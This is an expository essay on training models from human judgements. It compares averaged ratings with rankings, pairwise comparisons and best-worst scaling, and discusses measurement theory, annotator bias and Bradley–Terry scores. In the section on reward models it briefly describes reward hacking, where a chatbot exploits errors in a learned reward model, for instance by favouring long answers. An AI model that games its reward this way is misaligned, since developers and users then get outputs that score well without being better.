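# Learning rankings from human ratings instead of averaged scores

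## Ratings, rankings and the labels a model learns

Much of machine learning depends on people who label examples. An annotator listens to a voice recording, reads a review or looks at a photograph and records a judgement, and a model trains on many such judgements until it can predict them for unlabelled examples. Some judgements have a right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a bicycle. For others, such as how angry a voice sounds or how helpful an answer is, the only standard is what people think, and people differ. The usual practice is then to ask several annotators for a number and average the numbers. Critics hold that the numbers are reliable only as a record of which items a person placed above others, and that a model should learn this order instead. This is the ordinal approach. *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, by Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso, makes the fullest case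 for it, drawing on the study of emotion and arguing on psychological, statistical and practical grounds.

### From five opinions to one number

Suppose a chatbot gives two answers, A and B, to the same question, and five annotators score each answer for helpfulness. On their scale, 1 means useless, 2 poor, 3 adequate, 4 good and 5 excellent. Each score is a *rating*, a number or ordered category that one annotator gives to one item.

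| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.4 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |

To learn to predict helpfulness, a model needs a *target label* for each answer, which many papers call the ground truth. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) observes that the most common choice is the mean rating, which is 3.4 for A and 3.2 for B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and these targets. Training doesn't use the individual ratings, so the model cannot learn that three of the five annotators preferred A, or that the annotators were split over A but hardly disagreed about B.

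Working pipelines add more steps between the ratings and the labels a model learns. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how the chip company Nvidia assembled 21,362 chatbot answers with ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and discarded answers on which annotators still differed by more than two points. Together with the labelling vendor's own checks, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

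*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that collected preferences between the same answers, describes the last step, which is to average the three most similar scores and round to the nearest whole number. On the table above, that rule would keep 5, 4 and 4 for answer A and three 3s for answer B, giving targets of 4 and 3. The gap between the answers would grow from 0.2 to 1, and the scores from the two annotators who found A poor would be dropped.

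Developers don't have to reduce an item's ratings to a single target, though most systems still do. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), a method for bringing a language model's judgments closer to people's, trains on every individual rating and has the model predict how an item's ratings will spread across the scale.

### What each format demands of the annotator

An annotator rating one item has to keep other items in mind. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's example, someone scoring words for positivity has to score *good* no lower than *okay* and no higher than *great*, and so has to remember or guess the scores they gave earlier in the session.

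A *comparison* records that relation directly. The annotator sees two items and decides which has more of some quality, with no scale to interpret. The drawback is the number of judgements, because N items make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten items and 499,500 for a thousand. Few projects collect them all. If annotators never erred, an efficient sorting algorithm would need roughly 10,000 comparisons to rank a thousand items.

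Designers of comparison tasks must also decide whether to allow ties. Yannakakis and colleagues describe a popular questionnaire that lets annotators report no noticeable difference, and *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which draws on experts' judgements of images, counts a tie as half a win. The HelpSteer2-Preference team refused ties so that annotators could not avoid choosing. They also asked whether the preferred answer was slightly, plainly or much better, which reintroduces a small rating scale.

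A *ranking* is an ordering of two or more items, with or without ties. An annotator who ranks ten items settles 45 pairs in one go but has to hold all ten in view. *Best-worst choice*, which researchers usually call best-worst scaling, is a compromise. The annotator sees a handful of items, typically four, and picks only the one with most of the quality and the one with least. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, as *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) sets out. Two choices have settled five of the six pairs, and only B against C stays open. To turn many such choices into scores, *You are an expert annotator* (2024) uses a simple count:

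$$s(i) = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ was best} - \text{times } i \text{ was worst}}{\text{times } i \text{ was shown}}$$

An item that appears in eight sets, ranks first in five and last in one scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The total number of four-item sets usually needs to be only 1.5 to 2 times the number of items, so the work grows in proportion to the number of items, not its square.

These formats can yield different information about the same items. In the HelpSteer2 data, where the same annotators gave ratings and then preferences, Wang and colleagues found an overall preference for one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness ratings were equal. They conclude that comparison separates items that a five-point scale rates the same. That is probably right, though the figure slightly overstates the effect. Annotators could not declare a tie, and three people who each picked one answer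 as "slightly better" at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Chance agreement would be more common with four or five annotators, because the rule keeps only the three most similar preferences.

### What the numbers permit

People have long disputed whether ratings can be legitimately averaged. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation could be measured, but its nineteen members remained about as divided as when they started. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were really disagreeing about the meaning of the word *measurement*. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defined it broadly as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by how freely the numerals can be changed without losing the information they record.

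| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Stevens's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one substitution | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Also which is greater | Any increasing relabelling | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also which differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |

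A fourth type, the ratio scale, adds a true zero, as in length and weight. For nominal data, Stevens allowed counts and the most frequent value. For ordinal data he also allowed the median and percentiles, and for interval data he added the mean and standard deviation. He allowed a statistic if results based on it still hold after a permitted change to the numbers.

The two chatbot answers show how a ranking by means can depend on the choice of labels. If the five ratings are only ordinal, the labels 1, 2, 3.5, 4, 5 are as valid as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, since both run in the same order. Under the new labels, answer A still averages 3.4, but answer B rises from 3.2 to 3.6 and overtakes it. Any value for "adequate" above 3.25 and below 4 would also put B ahead. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 still place A higher, and annotators 4 and 5 still place B higher. A also still has the higher median, at 4, while B's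 median is 3 under the old labels and 3.5 under the new ones.

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, calls a statement meaningful for a scale if no permitted relabelling can turn it from true to false. "A has the higher mean" usually fails this test on an ordinal scale. However, no increasing relabelling can reverse the means if, at every level of the scale, A's share of ratings at or above that level is at least as large as B's, and at some level it is larger. Here A has the larger share at 4 and above (three of five, against one), but B has the larger share at 3 and above (all five, against three), so which mean is higher depends on the spacing between labels.

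Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, which he granted had often given psychologists fruitful results. He said these averages go wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object to using his scale types to decide which statistics to compute. Hand also describes the operational school of thought, which holds that a rating is simply what the measuring procedure produced. On that view, a mean rating is a fact about a panel and its scale, and it can be used to predict the panel's future ratings. Kiritchenko and Mohammad offer practical support for averaging. When they scored 3,207 English words and phrases from twenty ratings each, the mean did better than the median or the mode.

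Scale types do not settle whether to average ratings, but they do show what someone who averages is assuming, if the result is meant to describe the answers and not just how the panel used its scale. There are also options between treating ratings as full interval data and using only their order. When a scale has only a few levels, Hand suggests fixing the values of the two ends, varying the values of the middle levels between them, and checking whether the conclusion holds for every spacing one considers reasonable.

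### How far two orderings agree

If the data contain only an order, researchers need a measure of agreement that uses only order. Stevens pointed out that the usual rank correlation does not quite do this, because it treats successive ranks as equally spaced. *Kendall's tau* avoids the problem by counting pairs of items. It is the number of pairs that both orderings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

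Suppose one annotator ranks four items A, B, C, D from best to worst and another ranks them B, A, C, D. They disagree about A and B and agree about the other five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A third annotator, who ranks them D, A, B, C, disagrees with the first about the three pairs that include D and agrees about the other three, so tau is 0. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Some variants of tau adjust for ties, which matters for ratings because a five-point scale produces many ties.

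### Scores behind the comparisons

Comparisons are hard to use directly, partly because they conflict with one another. Most statistical methods therefore assume that each item has a *latent score*, an unobserved number for its quality or intensity, and infer these scores from the comparisons.

The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone started from the fact that someone shown the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will not always prefer the same one. He concluded that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value, and that the person picks whichever makes the stronger impression at that moment. The preference will then reverse often if the specimens are nearly equal in quality, and hardly ever if they are far apart. The proportion of judgements in favour of one specimen therefore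 indicates how far apart the two are.

In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, all impressions fluctuate equally and independently along a normal curve. The difference between two of them then has a standard deviation √2 times that of each one, and

$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,x_{12}$$

where S₁ and S₂ are the latent scores and x₁₂ is the point on the standard normal curve below which the observed proportion of judgements falls. The *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952 has the same structure with a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

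$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If answer i has a score of 2 and answer j a score of 1, the probability that an annotator prefers i is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If a third answer, k, has a score of 0, the annotator prefers j to k with probability 0.73 as well, and i to k with probability 0.88. Comparisons of i with k could refute that last prediction. Thurstone's Case V, given the same two proportions of 0.73, predicts 0.89, so the choice between the two curves seldom matters much in this range. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats both as members of one family, in which the probability depends only on the difference between two scores and the amount of noise.

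Both models infer distances from inconsistency among judgements that each contain only order. If every annotator always preferred i to j, the data would show that i is better but set no limit on how much better. Converting the frequency of a preference into a distance also depends on the assumed shape of the fluctuations. Thurstone called the psychological scale an artificial construct and defined its spacing so that the fluctuations would be normally distributed. He also warned that pooling different people's judgements is safe only if the group is not split by prejudices for or against particular features of the specimens.

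Comparisons cannot determine where the scale begins. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability as 2 and 1, because the added 100 cancels in the subtraction. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences can be estimated, so analysts have to fix the scores by convention. Shah and colleagues make them sum to zero. If annotators only compare answers to the same question, each question's scores can have a different added constant. Wang and colleagues raised this objection to Bradley–Terry scores in the HelpSteer2 paper, because a 4 on one question need not mean a better answer than a 2 on another.

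### Why reward models raise the stakes

A *reward model* learns from human judgements to score an AI system's outputs, so that developers can train the system towards higher scores. For a chatbot, it is typically a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Some developers fit that number to ratings, as Nvidia did with HelpSteer2. More often, they replace numerical labels with comparisons and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher, an approach that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as the field's central move. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

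No person rates most of those new answers, so what the reward model learned from its labels replaces human judgement. The chatbot can then learn to exploit errors that would only lower an ordinary classifier's accuracy. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn of this as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly designed reward and behaves unpredictably. Comparisons carry errors of their own. Wang and colleagues note that longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a reward model trained only on preferences may learn to reward length itself, and they count this as a reason to prefer detailed ratings.

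### The ordinal case in four premises

The argument for training on order, as Yannakakis and colleagues and others make it, comes down to four claims.

1. *Annotators use rating scales differently.* Each has a private response function, a rule that turns a felt quality into a point on the scale, and one person's 4 may be another's 3.
2. *Averaging assumes that they do not.* A mean treats a 4 as the same amount of quality whoever gave it, and the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.
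3. *Order keeps what annotators share.* If each person's rule at least gives higher numbers to better items, the order of that person's ratings survives whatever the rule does to the spacing.
4. *Models trained on order are better for it.* They predict human judgements of new items more accurately, or hold up better on new people and new data.

All of this can hold even if the quality itself is more than ordinal. Yannakakis and colleagues cite experiments in which people made graded comparisons of emotional intensity, and the scores that researchers reconstructed from them passed tests for interval structure. They think this suggests that the problem comes from assigning a number to the experience rather than from the experience itself, but they add that the finding concerns intensity and may not apply to other dimensions of emotion.

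The third premise requires each annotator's rule to stay the same through a session, since otherwise even one person's ratings will misstate the order. It also requires different annotators to agree to some extent on which items are better, since otherwise there is no shared order to keep. The fourth premise is an empirical claim that does not follow from the other three. Averaging over enough people might cancel out the distortions in individual ratings, and a model might gain more from the distances between items, which a ranking discards, than it loses from the distortions.

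## Why the same number means different things from different annotators

The ordinal case starts from the premise that each annotator turns feelings into ratings by a private rule, the response function. If annotator *a* feels that item *i* has intensity $s_{ai}$, the rating is

$$r_{ai} = f_a(s_{ai})$$

where $f_a$ is that annotator's response function. Two annotators can therefore rate an item differently because they use the scale differently, or because the item strikes them differently. A dataset normally holds only the ratings, which makes the two causes hard to tell apart.

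### Four ways of using a scale, and one real disagreement

Suppose annotators rate the anger in five voice recordings, V to Z, on a scale from 0 to 10. In the table, each row below annotator 1's shows another annotator who differs from annotator 1 in only one way.

| | V | W | X | Y | Z | Same order as annotator 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| Shift | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Yes |
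| Stretch | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Uneven steps | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| Drift | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | No |
| Real disagreement | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | No |

The annotator with the *shift* hears the same anger as annotator 1 but adds two points to every rating. Lenient and strict teachers differ in this way when they mark. The annotator who *stretches* the scale doubles every gap between ratings and uses the extremes more. The annotator with *uneven steps* matches annotator 1's ratings up to X and then jumps by four points, perhaps because they think of voices as either calm or furious and rarely use the numbers in between.

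*Drift* is a change in the response function during a session. Here the annotator heard Z, Y and X first and was adding two points by the time V and W played, so W scores higher than X and the same as Y. The last annotator uses the scale exactly as annotator 1 does but hears more anger in W than in Y, perhaps because W is quiet and sarcastic. A researcher can tell drift from disagreement by playing the recordings again in another order. Drift would then raise the scores of different recordings, while a real disagreement about W and Y would persist.

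No such check separates a lenient annotator from one who really hears more anger in every voice. In *Tracing emotion*, Cowie, McKeown and Douglas-Cowie (2012) warn against assuming that divergent ratings are faulty. They cite evidence that people perceive emotion differently depending on their mood, emotional intelligence and culture, and argue that a method that hid these differences would misrepresent the facts.

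### Evidence from questionnaires and tracing

In *Ratings are Overrated!*, a short review for human-computer interaction researchers, Yannakakis and Martínez (2015) collect reasons to expect all four distortions. Two people who find a device equally easy to use may rate it differently, one as "very easy" and the other as "extremely easy". Some people rarely use the ends of a scale, or favour one end, so the step from "fairly" to "extremely" may be larger than the step from "moderately" to "fairly". People also sometimes give higher ratings to whatever they try last. Yannakakis and Martínez advise never comparing ratings from different people.

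That advice is stricter than the evidence in the review requires, because the review doesn't estimate how large the distortions are, and some may be small. Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, also criticize rating scales but note that acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with a questionnaire's statements, seems to have very little effect on ratings of emotional intensity in typical settings.

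Yannakakis and colleagues cite research on more than 3,500 students in 19 countries and report that rankings reduced response biases better than ratings did. The title of the paper they cite is about culture and response styles and doesn't mention rankings, so the comparison relies on their account of it. Rankings also have a built-in advantage, because a person who must put items in order can't favour high or extreme numbers. The result fits the idea that response styles differ between countries, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between two countries' average ratings comes from style rather than opinion.

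In the study of emotion, much of the evidence comes from tracing, in which an annotator watches a recording and moves a cursor to report how the emotion seems to rise and fall. Cowie's group in Belfast developed a widely used tracing tool, FeelTrace, which records valence (how positive or negative the emotion seems) and activation (how energetic it seems) as numbers between −1 and 1. In early trials, each recording showed one fairly steady emotion, and annotators' average scores agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients of concordance of 0.963 for valence and 0.978 for activation.

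Annotators agreed much less when the emotion changed within a recording. The figures below are values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency among annotators, from iBUG's *SEMAINE database*. In the database's conversations, an operator plays a character and tries to draw the other person into a particular emotional state. Yannakakis and colleagues, who reproduce the figures, note that researchers almost always accept an alpha of 0.7 and seldom accept one below 0.6.

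| | Intensity | Valence | Activation | Power | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean level of the trace | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Mean size of rises | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Mean size of falls | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Annotators agreed well about which recordings were more positive overall, but poorly about how far valence rose and fell. Differences in leniency cannot explain the poor agreement, because adding a constant to a whole trace leaves its rises and falls unchanged. Differences in how widely annotators spread their scores explain little of it, since alpha is still 0.89 when two annotators agree perfectly except that one spreads the scores twice as widely. The remaining explanations are uneven steps, drift, careless tracing and real differences in what people noticed. In one clip of about five minutes, some annotators traced rapid swings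 and others a gradual change, which looks like more than a difference in how they used the scale. Ranking the recordings by the size of their rises would probably not help much, since annotators who agree this little are likely to rank them differently.

Annotators may agree more about the direction of change than about absolute values. In *Annotation and Processing of Continuous Emotional Attributes*, Metallinou and Narayanan (2013) had seven annotators trace the emotions of actors in 50 improvised scenes, with three or four annotators for each actor. In one example, three annotators' traces of activation rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.67, but differed in their values. The researchers saw the same pattern in several other recordings and concluded that people describe emotion better in relative than in absolute terms.

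Their summary figures overstate agreement because the team kept only annotators whose traces correlated above 0.45 with at least one other annotator's. No pair reached that level for 20 of the 100 actor-recordings on activation, 16 on valence and 27 on dominance. Correlation also stays the same when a trace is shifted or stretched, so a high correlation cannot show that annotators who agree on the trend disagree on the values for any deeper reason than leniency. It does show that traces can have similar shapes at different levels, which is the part of the case for rankings that tracing supports best.

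### Relative judgement, or a hard reporting task

Yannakakis and colleagues think ratings may have a more basic problem than careless or idiosyncratic use of a scale. They draw on theories in which people judge things only by comparing them with other things. If that is right, an annotator has no absolute intensity to report. Or the feeling may have a definite intensity that people find hard to put a number on. Either way, ratings can be untrustworthy as numbers, but if intensities exist, a better method of questioning might recover how far apart the items are, which a ranking leaves out.

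The oldest theory is the psychologist Harry Helson's account of the *adaptation level*, developed in the 1940s. Helson held that people experience a stimulus as a departure from a default level, which is a weighted average of what they have met before. If an annotator has just heard three recordings with an anger of 2, and the default is the simple average of those three, a recording at 5 is three points above it. After three recordings at 8, the same recording is three points below. Recordings that deserve the same rating may therefore receive different ones at the start and end of a session, so Yannakakis and colleagues doubt that equal ratings at different points in a session mean the same thing.

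In Helson's theory, experience is relative but not merely ordinal, just as heights are measured relative to sea level but still differ by a definite number of metres. If each experience is a stimulus minus a moving default, then items judged at the same moment lie at definite distances from each other. The theory therefore predicts shift and drift in ratings but gives no reason to expect uneven steps. It supports showing annotators two items together more than it supports taking the order from ratings they gave an hour apart.

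Neil Stewart and colleagues proposed a more thoroughly ordinal theory in 2006 to explain economic decisions. In their model, a person recalls a sample of similar cases, compares the new case with each of them, and values it by its rank in the sample, without using an underlying scale. Suppose an annotator remembers recordings with anger levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. A new recording at 5 is angrier than four of the five, so it gets a value of 0.8. Moving from 5 to 8 leaves the value at 0.8, but an equally large move from 1.5 to 4.5 raises it from 0.2 to 0.8. The value changes faster where the remembered cases are closer together, so it depends on which cases the annotator remembers. An annotator who remembers 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 would give the recording at 5 a value of only 0.2.

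If people judge emotion this way, their judgements are ordinal by nature. But we could not tell from ratings alone whether they do. Someone who feels a definite intensity, and then picks a number by recalling how many past recordings seemed angrier, would give the same ratings. Stewart's model is also about economic choices, so applying it to hearing anger in a voice is an analogy.

Anchoring gives weaker support. When people estimate a quantity, a starting value tends to pull their answer towards it, and Yannakakis and colleagues infer that people judge options against reference points rather than assigning them values directly. But Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in 1974 with factual questions, such as what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. That percentage has a definite value regardless of the anchor. Anchoring therefore shows that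 people have trouble producing numbers, but not whether the thing they are judging has a magnitude.

Some neuroscience evidence comes closer to the experience itself because it measures a comparison that happens before any report. Yannakakis and colleagues describe recordings from monkeys in which neurons that represent an option fire more as its value increases and less as the value of the alternatives increases. However, the recordings concern rewards on offer, and the firing rates are graded, so they are evidence that neurons encode value relative to the alternatives, not that they encode only a ranking.

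In the 2017 conference version of their paper, Yannakakis and colleagues argue that emotions are intrinsically relative, but they add that the evidence is not conclusive. The later journal version leaves the question open.

### A test for definite distances

Yannakakis and colleagues cite graded comparisons as a sign that the trouble lies in how people report their feelings. The comparisons come from *Metric scales for emotion measurement*, in which Junge and Reisenzein (2016) asked whether feelings have intensities with meaningful distances between them. They ran three studies, each with 34 to 39 students, on six emotions: pleasantness and disgust at pictures, surprise and amusement at trivia, and relief and disappointment at lottery results. In the disgust task, for example, each student saw all 66 pairs of twelve pictures, chose the more disgusting one in each pair and rated how much more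 disgusting it was, from "just barely more" to "extremely more".

A statistical model then inferred an intensity for each picture and each student, using only the order of these answers. If the intensities are real quantities, their differences must obey simple arithmetic. For any four pictures,

$$\text{if } s_1 - s_2 \ge s_3 - s_4, \text{ then } s_1 - s_3 \ge s_2 - s_4$$

because the second inequality is the first with its terms rearranged. With intensities of 9, 5, 4 and 2, the first pair of differences is 4 and 2, and the second is 5 and 3. Someone who could only say which picture was worse, with no sense of how much, would have no reason to answer consistently with this rule.

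The researchers allowed for mistakes. For each student, they simulated a judge who followed the rule but made random errors at that student's estimated rate. They failed students who did significantly worse than the simulation or got no more than half the cases right. Between 71% and 97% passed, depending on the emotion. This counts in favour of definite distances, but the test is lenient. Those who passed answered only 59% to 68% of the test cases correctly on average, when guessing would give about 50%, and the researchers did not measure how often the test would fail someone whose feelings lacked interval structure.

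They then checked whether the students' ordinary ratings rose in a straight line with the inferred intensities, allowing for random error. On average, 64% of the students who had passed the first test failed this one. Their ratings still correlated strongly with the inferred intensities, at roughly 0.8 to 0.9 on average. But the differences between most students' ratings were apparently not proportional to the differences they felt, as one would expect if the steps on their scales were uneven.

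More students passed the straight-line test when they placed small prints of the pictures along a one-metre ruler and could rearrange them until satisfied. On average for pleasantness and disgust, 66% passed with the ruler, compared with 33% for ordinary ratings of the same pictures. The ruler task came last, so practice may explain part of the gain. But if the same people can give more proportionate numbers when they see all the items at once, the difficulty is at least partly in the reporting.

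These results suggest that, at least for intensity, people can sense a distance between feelings but find it hard to express as a number. Other dimensions may differ, since FeelTrace annotators also agreed best about rises and falls in intensity. Another limitation is that the students were reporting their own feelings, whereas annotators usually judge someone else's.

### Standardising each annotator's scores

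Someone who wants to keep averaging can reply that shifts and stretches are easy to remove. For each annotator, subtract the mean $m_a$ of that person's ratings and divide by their standard deviation $d_a$:

$$z_{ai} = \frac{r_{ai} - m_a}{d_a}$$

If an annotator's response function is a straight line, $f_a(s) = \alpha_a + \beta_a s$ with $\beta_a$ positive, then $\alpha_a$ disappears in the subtraction and $\beta_a$ in the division. For the five voice recordings, the results are:

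| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Shift | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Stretch | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Uneven steps | −1.15 | −0.79 | −0.43 | 1.01 | 1.36 |
| Drift | −1.07 | 0.27 | −1.07 | 0.27 | 1.60 |

The lenient annotator and the one who stretches the scale now match annotator 1 exactly, so averaging their scores introduces no distortion. This is a strong reply to the simplest version of the ordinal argument, that one person's 4 is another's 3. When every annotator rates the same large set of items and the response functions are nearly linear, standardising removes the problem and keeps the distances that a ranking would discard.

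Standardising each annotator's scores works badly when each annotator rates few items. If an annotator rates only two items and gives them different ratings, the standardised scores are always −1 and 1, whether the ratings were 4 and 5 or 0 and 10. With somewhat more items, the annotator's mean still depends on which items they happened to receive. Suppose the items' true intensities have a standard deviation of 2 points and annotators' leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5. Ignoring other noise, subtracting the mean of *n* randomly assigned items removes a variance of 0.5² = 0.25 and adds a variance of 2²/*n*. With fewer than 16 items per annotator, the correction therefore adds more variance than it removes.

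If annotators receive systematically different items, standardising their ratings can create disagreement where there was none, and collecting more ratings doesn't help. Suppose two annotators use the scale identically. One rates recordings V, W and X as 2, 3 and 4, and the other rates X, Y and Z as 4, 5 and 6. After standardising, X scores 1.22 from the first annotator, for whom it was the angriest recording, and −1.22 from the second, for whom it was the mildest. Pairwise orders from the same ratings don't conflict, because the first annotator put X above V and W, the second put it below Y and Z, and both are right.

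Standardising also erases real differences in level, such as when one annotator hears more anger in every voice. And it cannot restore differences lost at the end of the scale. A lenient annotator who would rate three items 4, 5 and 6 has to rate them 4, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale, so the last two items are tied, and they stay tied in a ranking taken from those ratings.

Uneven steps are the most serious limit because they remain even when every annotator rates every item. In the table, the gap between X and Y is 0.71 for annotator 1 but 1.44 for the annotator with uneven steps, and no subtraction or division can make the two sets of scores match. Junge and Reisenzein's students each rated every item, and most of their ratings still failed the straight-line test. Correcting such ratings while keeping the distances between items requires a model that estimates where each annotator moves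 from one rating level to the next.

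## What averaging ratings does to the target label

Most pipelines average the raw ratings without estimating any annotator's response function. The average can put two items in a questionable order for three reasons: one annotator may use a wider range of the scale than the others, its steps may be uneven, or different people may have rated the two items. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. In the ratings below, three annotators scored four new chatbot answers from 1 to 5. Answers A and B are an example of wide scale use, and C and D are an example of uneven steps.

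| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Answer B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Answer C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Answer D | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.33 |

### One annotator with a wide scale

Answer A has a higher mean than B, although annotators 2 and 3 both rated B higher. Annotator 1 rated A four points above B, and the other two each rated B one point above A, so A's total is two points higher. Annotators who leave wider gaps between their ratings have more influence on the order of the means.

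Annotator 1 may think A is far better, or may just give 1s and 5s freely. If it is only a habit, a more restrained annotator with the same opinion might have given A a 4 and B a 3. A's mean would then fall to 3 and B's would rise to 3.33, putting B ahead. A majority vote would choose B either way. It is debatable whether one strong preference should outweigh two weak ones, but averaging gives annotator 1 the extra weight even if the preference isn't strong.

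### Uneven steps

Answer D has a higher mean than C, but this order depends on the numbers assigned to the rating levels. Suppose annotators consider the lowest level, a useless answer, far below the other four, and consider those four close together. Labels of 1, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 would reflect this. With these labels, the same ratings give C a mean of 4 and D a mean of 3.5, so C ranks higher.

Here the majority preference matches the original mean, since annotators 2 and 3 prefer D under any labels that keep the levels in order. Changing the labels changes how much annotator 1's low rating of D counts against the high ratings from annotators 2 and 3.

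### When no relabelling can reverse two means

A simple identity shows which leads are open to this kind of reversal. An item rated 4 has climbed the steps from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. An item's mean is therefore the lowest label plus the size of each step times the share of ratings that climbed it. For two items X and Y on a scale with K levels labelled $l_1$ to $l_K$,

$$\bar{X} - \bar{Y} = \sum_{k=2}^{K} (l_k - l_{k-1})\,(p_k^X - p_k^Y)$$

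where $p_k$ is the share of an item's ratings at level k or above. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, use a more general form of this identity to check results from survey research. The shares for the four answers are:

| Share of ratings at or above | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Answer B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Answer C | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0 | 0 |
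| Answer D | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If X's share of ratings at or above each level is at least as large as Y's, and larger for at least one level, X has the higher mean under any relabelling that keeps the levels in order, because every step between levels is positive. Statisticians call this condition *first-order stochastic dominance*. If X's share is smaller at some level, a relabelling that makes the step up to that level large enough will give Y the higher mean.

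A dominates B, so no relabelling that applies to all three annotators can put B ahead. A's lead still depends on the wide gap that one annotator left between the two. D doesn't dominate C, because C has the larger share at levels 2 and 3. Uneven steps between levels and one annotator's wide use of the scale are therefore different problems.

Dominance does not capture this because it does not depend on who gave which rating. Suppose annotators 1, 2 and 3 had instead given B ratings of 4, 1 and 3. The shares and means would be the same, but two annotators would now prefer A and the third would rate the answers equally. Averaging therefore gives the same result for a panel that mostly prefers B as for one in which nobody does.

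### Who rated what

The last distortion can occur even when annotators agree about quality. Suppose a lenient annotator rates only answer E and a strict one rates only answer F. The numbers in brackets are the ratings each would have given the other answer.

| | Answer E | Answer F |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient annotator | 4 | (5) |
| Strict annotator | (2) | 3 |
| Mean of the ratings collected | 4 | 3 |
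| Mean if both had rated both | 3 | 4 |

Both annotators would rank F above E, but E gets the higher target label. The error is not visible in the shares because E dominates F in the ratings collected. If both annotators had rated both answers, leniency would have raised the two means equally and not changed their order.

When that is impractical, more annotators help. Suppose each item has its own *k* annotators, drawn at random, and their leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two items' mean scores then has a standard deviation of 0.5√(2/*k*) from leniency alone, which is 0.41 points with three annotators per item and 0.16 with twenty. Standardising each annotator's scores can also help if each has rated enough comparable items. Using each annotator's own ranking avoids the error, but it yields no training data in the two-annotator example because neither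 annotator rated both answers.

### What the mean hides

An accurate mean can match no annotator's opinion. If two annotators rate an answer 1 and two rate it 5, its target label is 3, the same as for an answer that all four rated 3. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with invented survey data in which 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad.

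| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

More Marines than students are always sad, and many more are never sad. Averaging hides this. With labels from 1 to 5, the students' mean is 3.62 and the Marines' is 2.75, which suggests that students are sadder. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that rank-based tests don't solve the problem, because they also reduce each group to a central tendency. They recommend checking whether one distribution dominates the other before comparing any averages. They also provide a statistical test for dominance, because dominance in a sample may not hold in the population. This caution matters for target labels, which often rest on three to five ratings.

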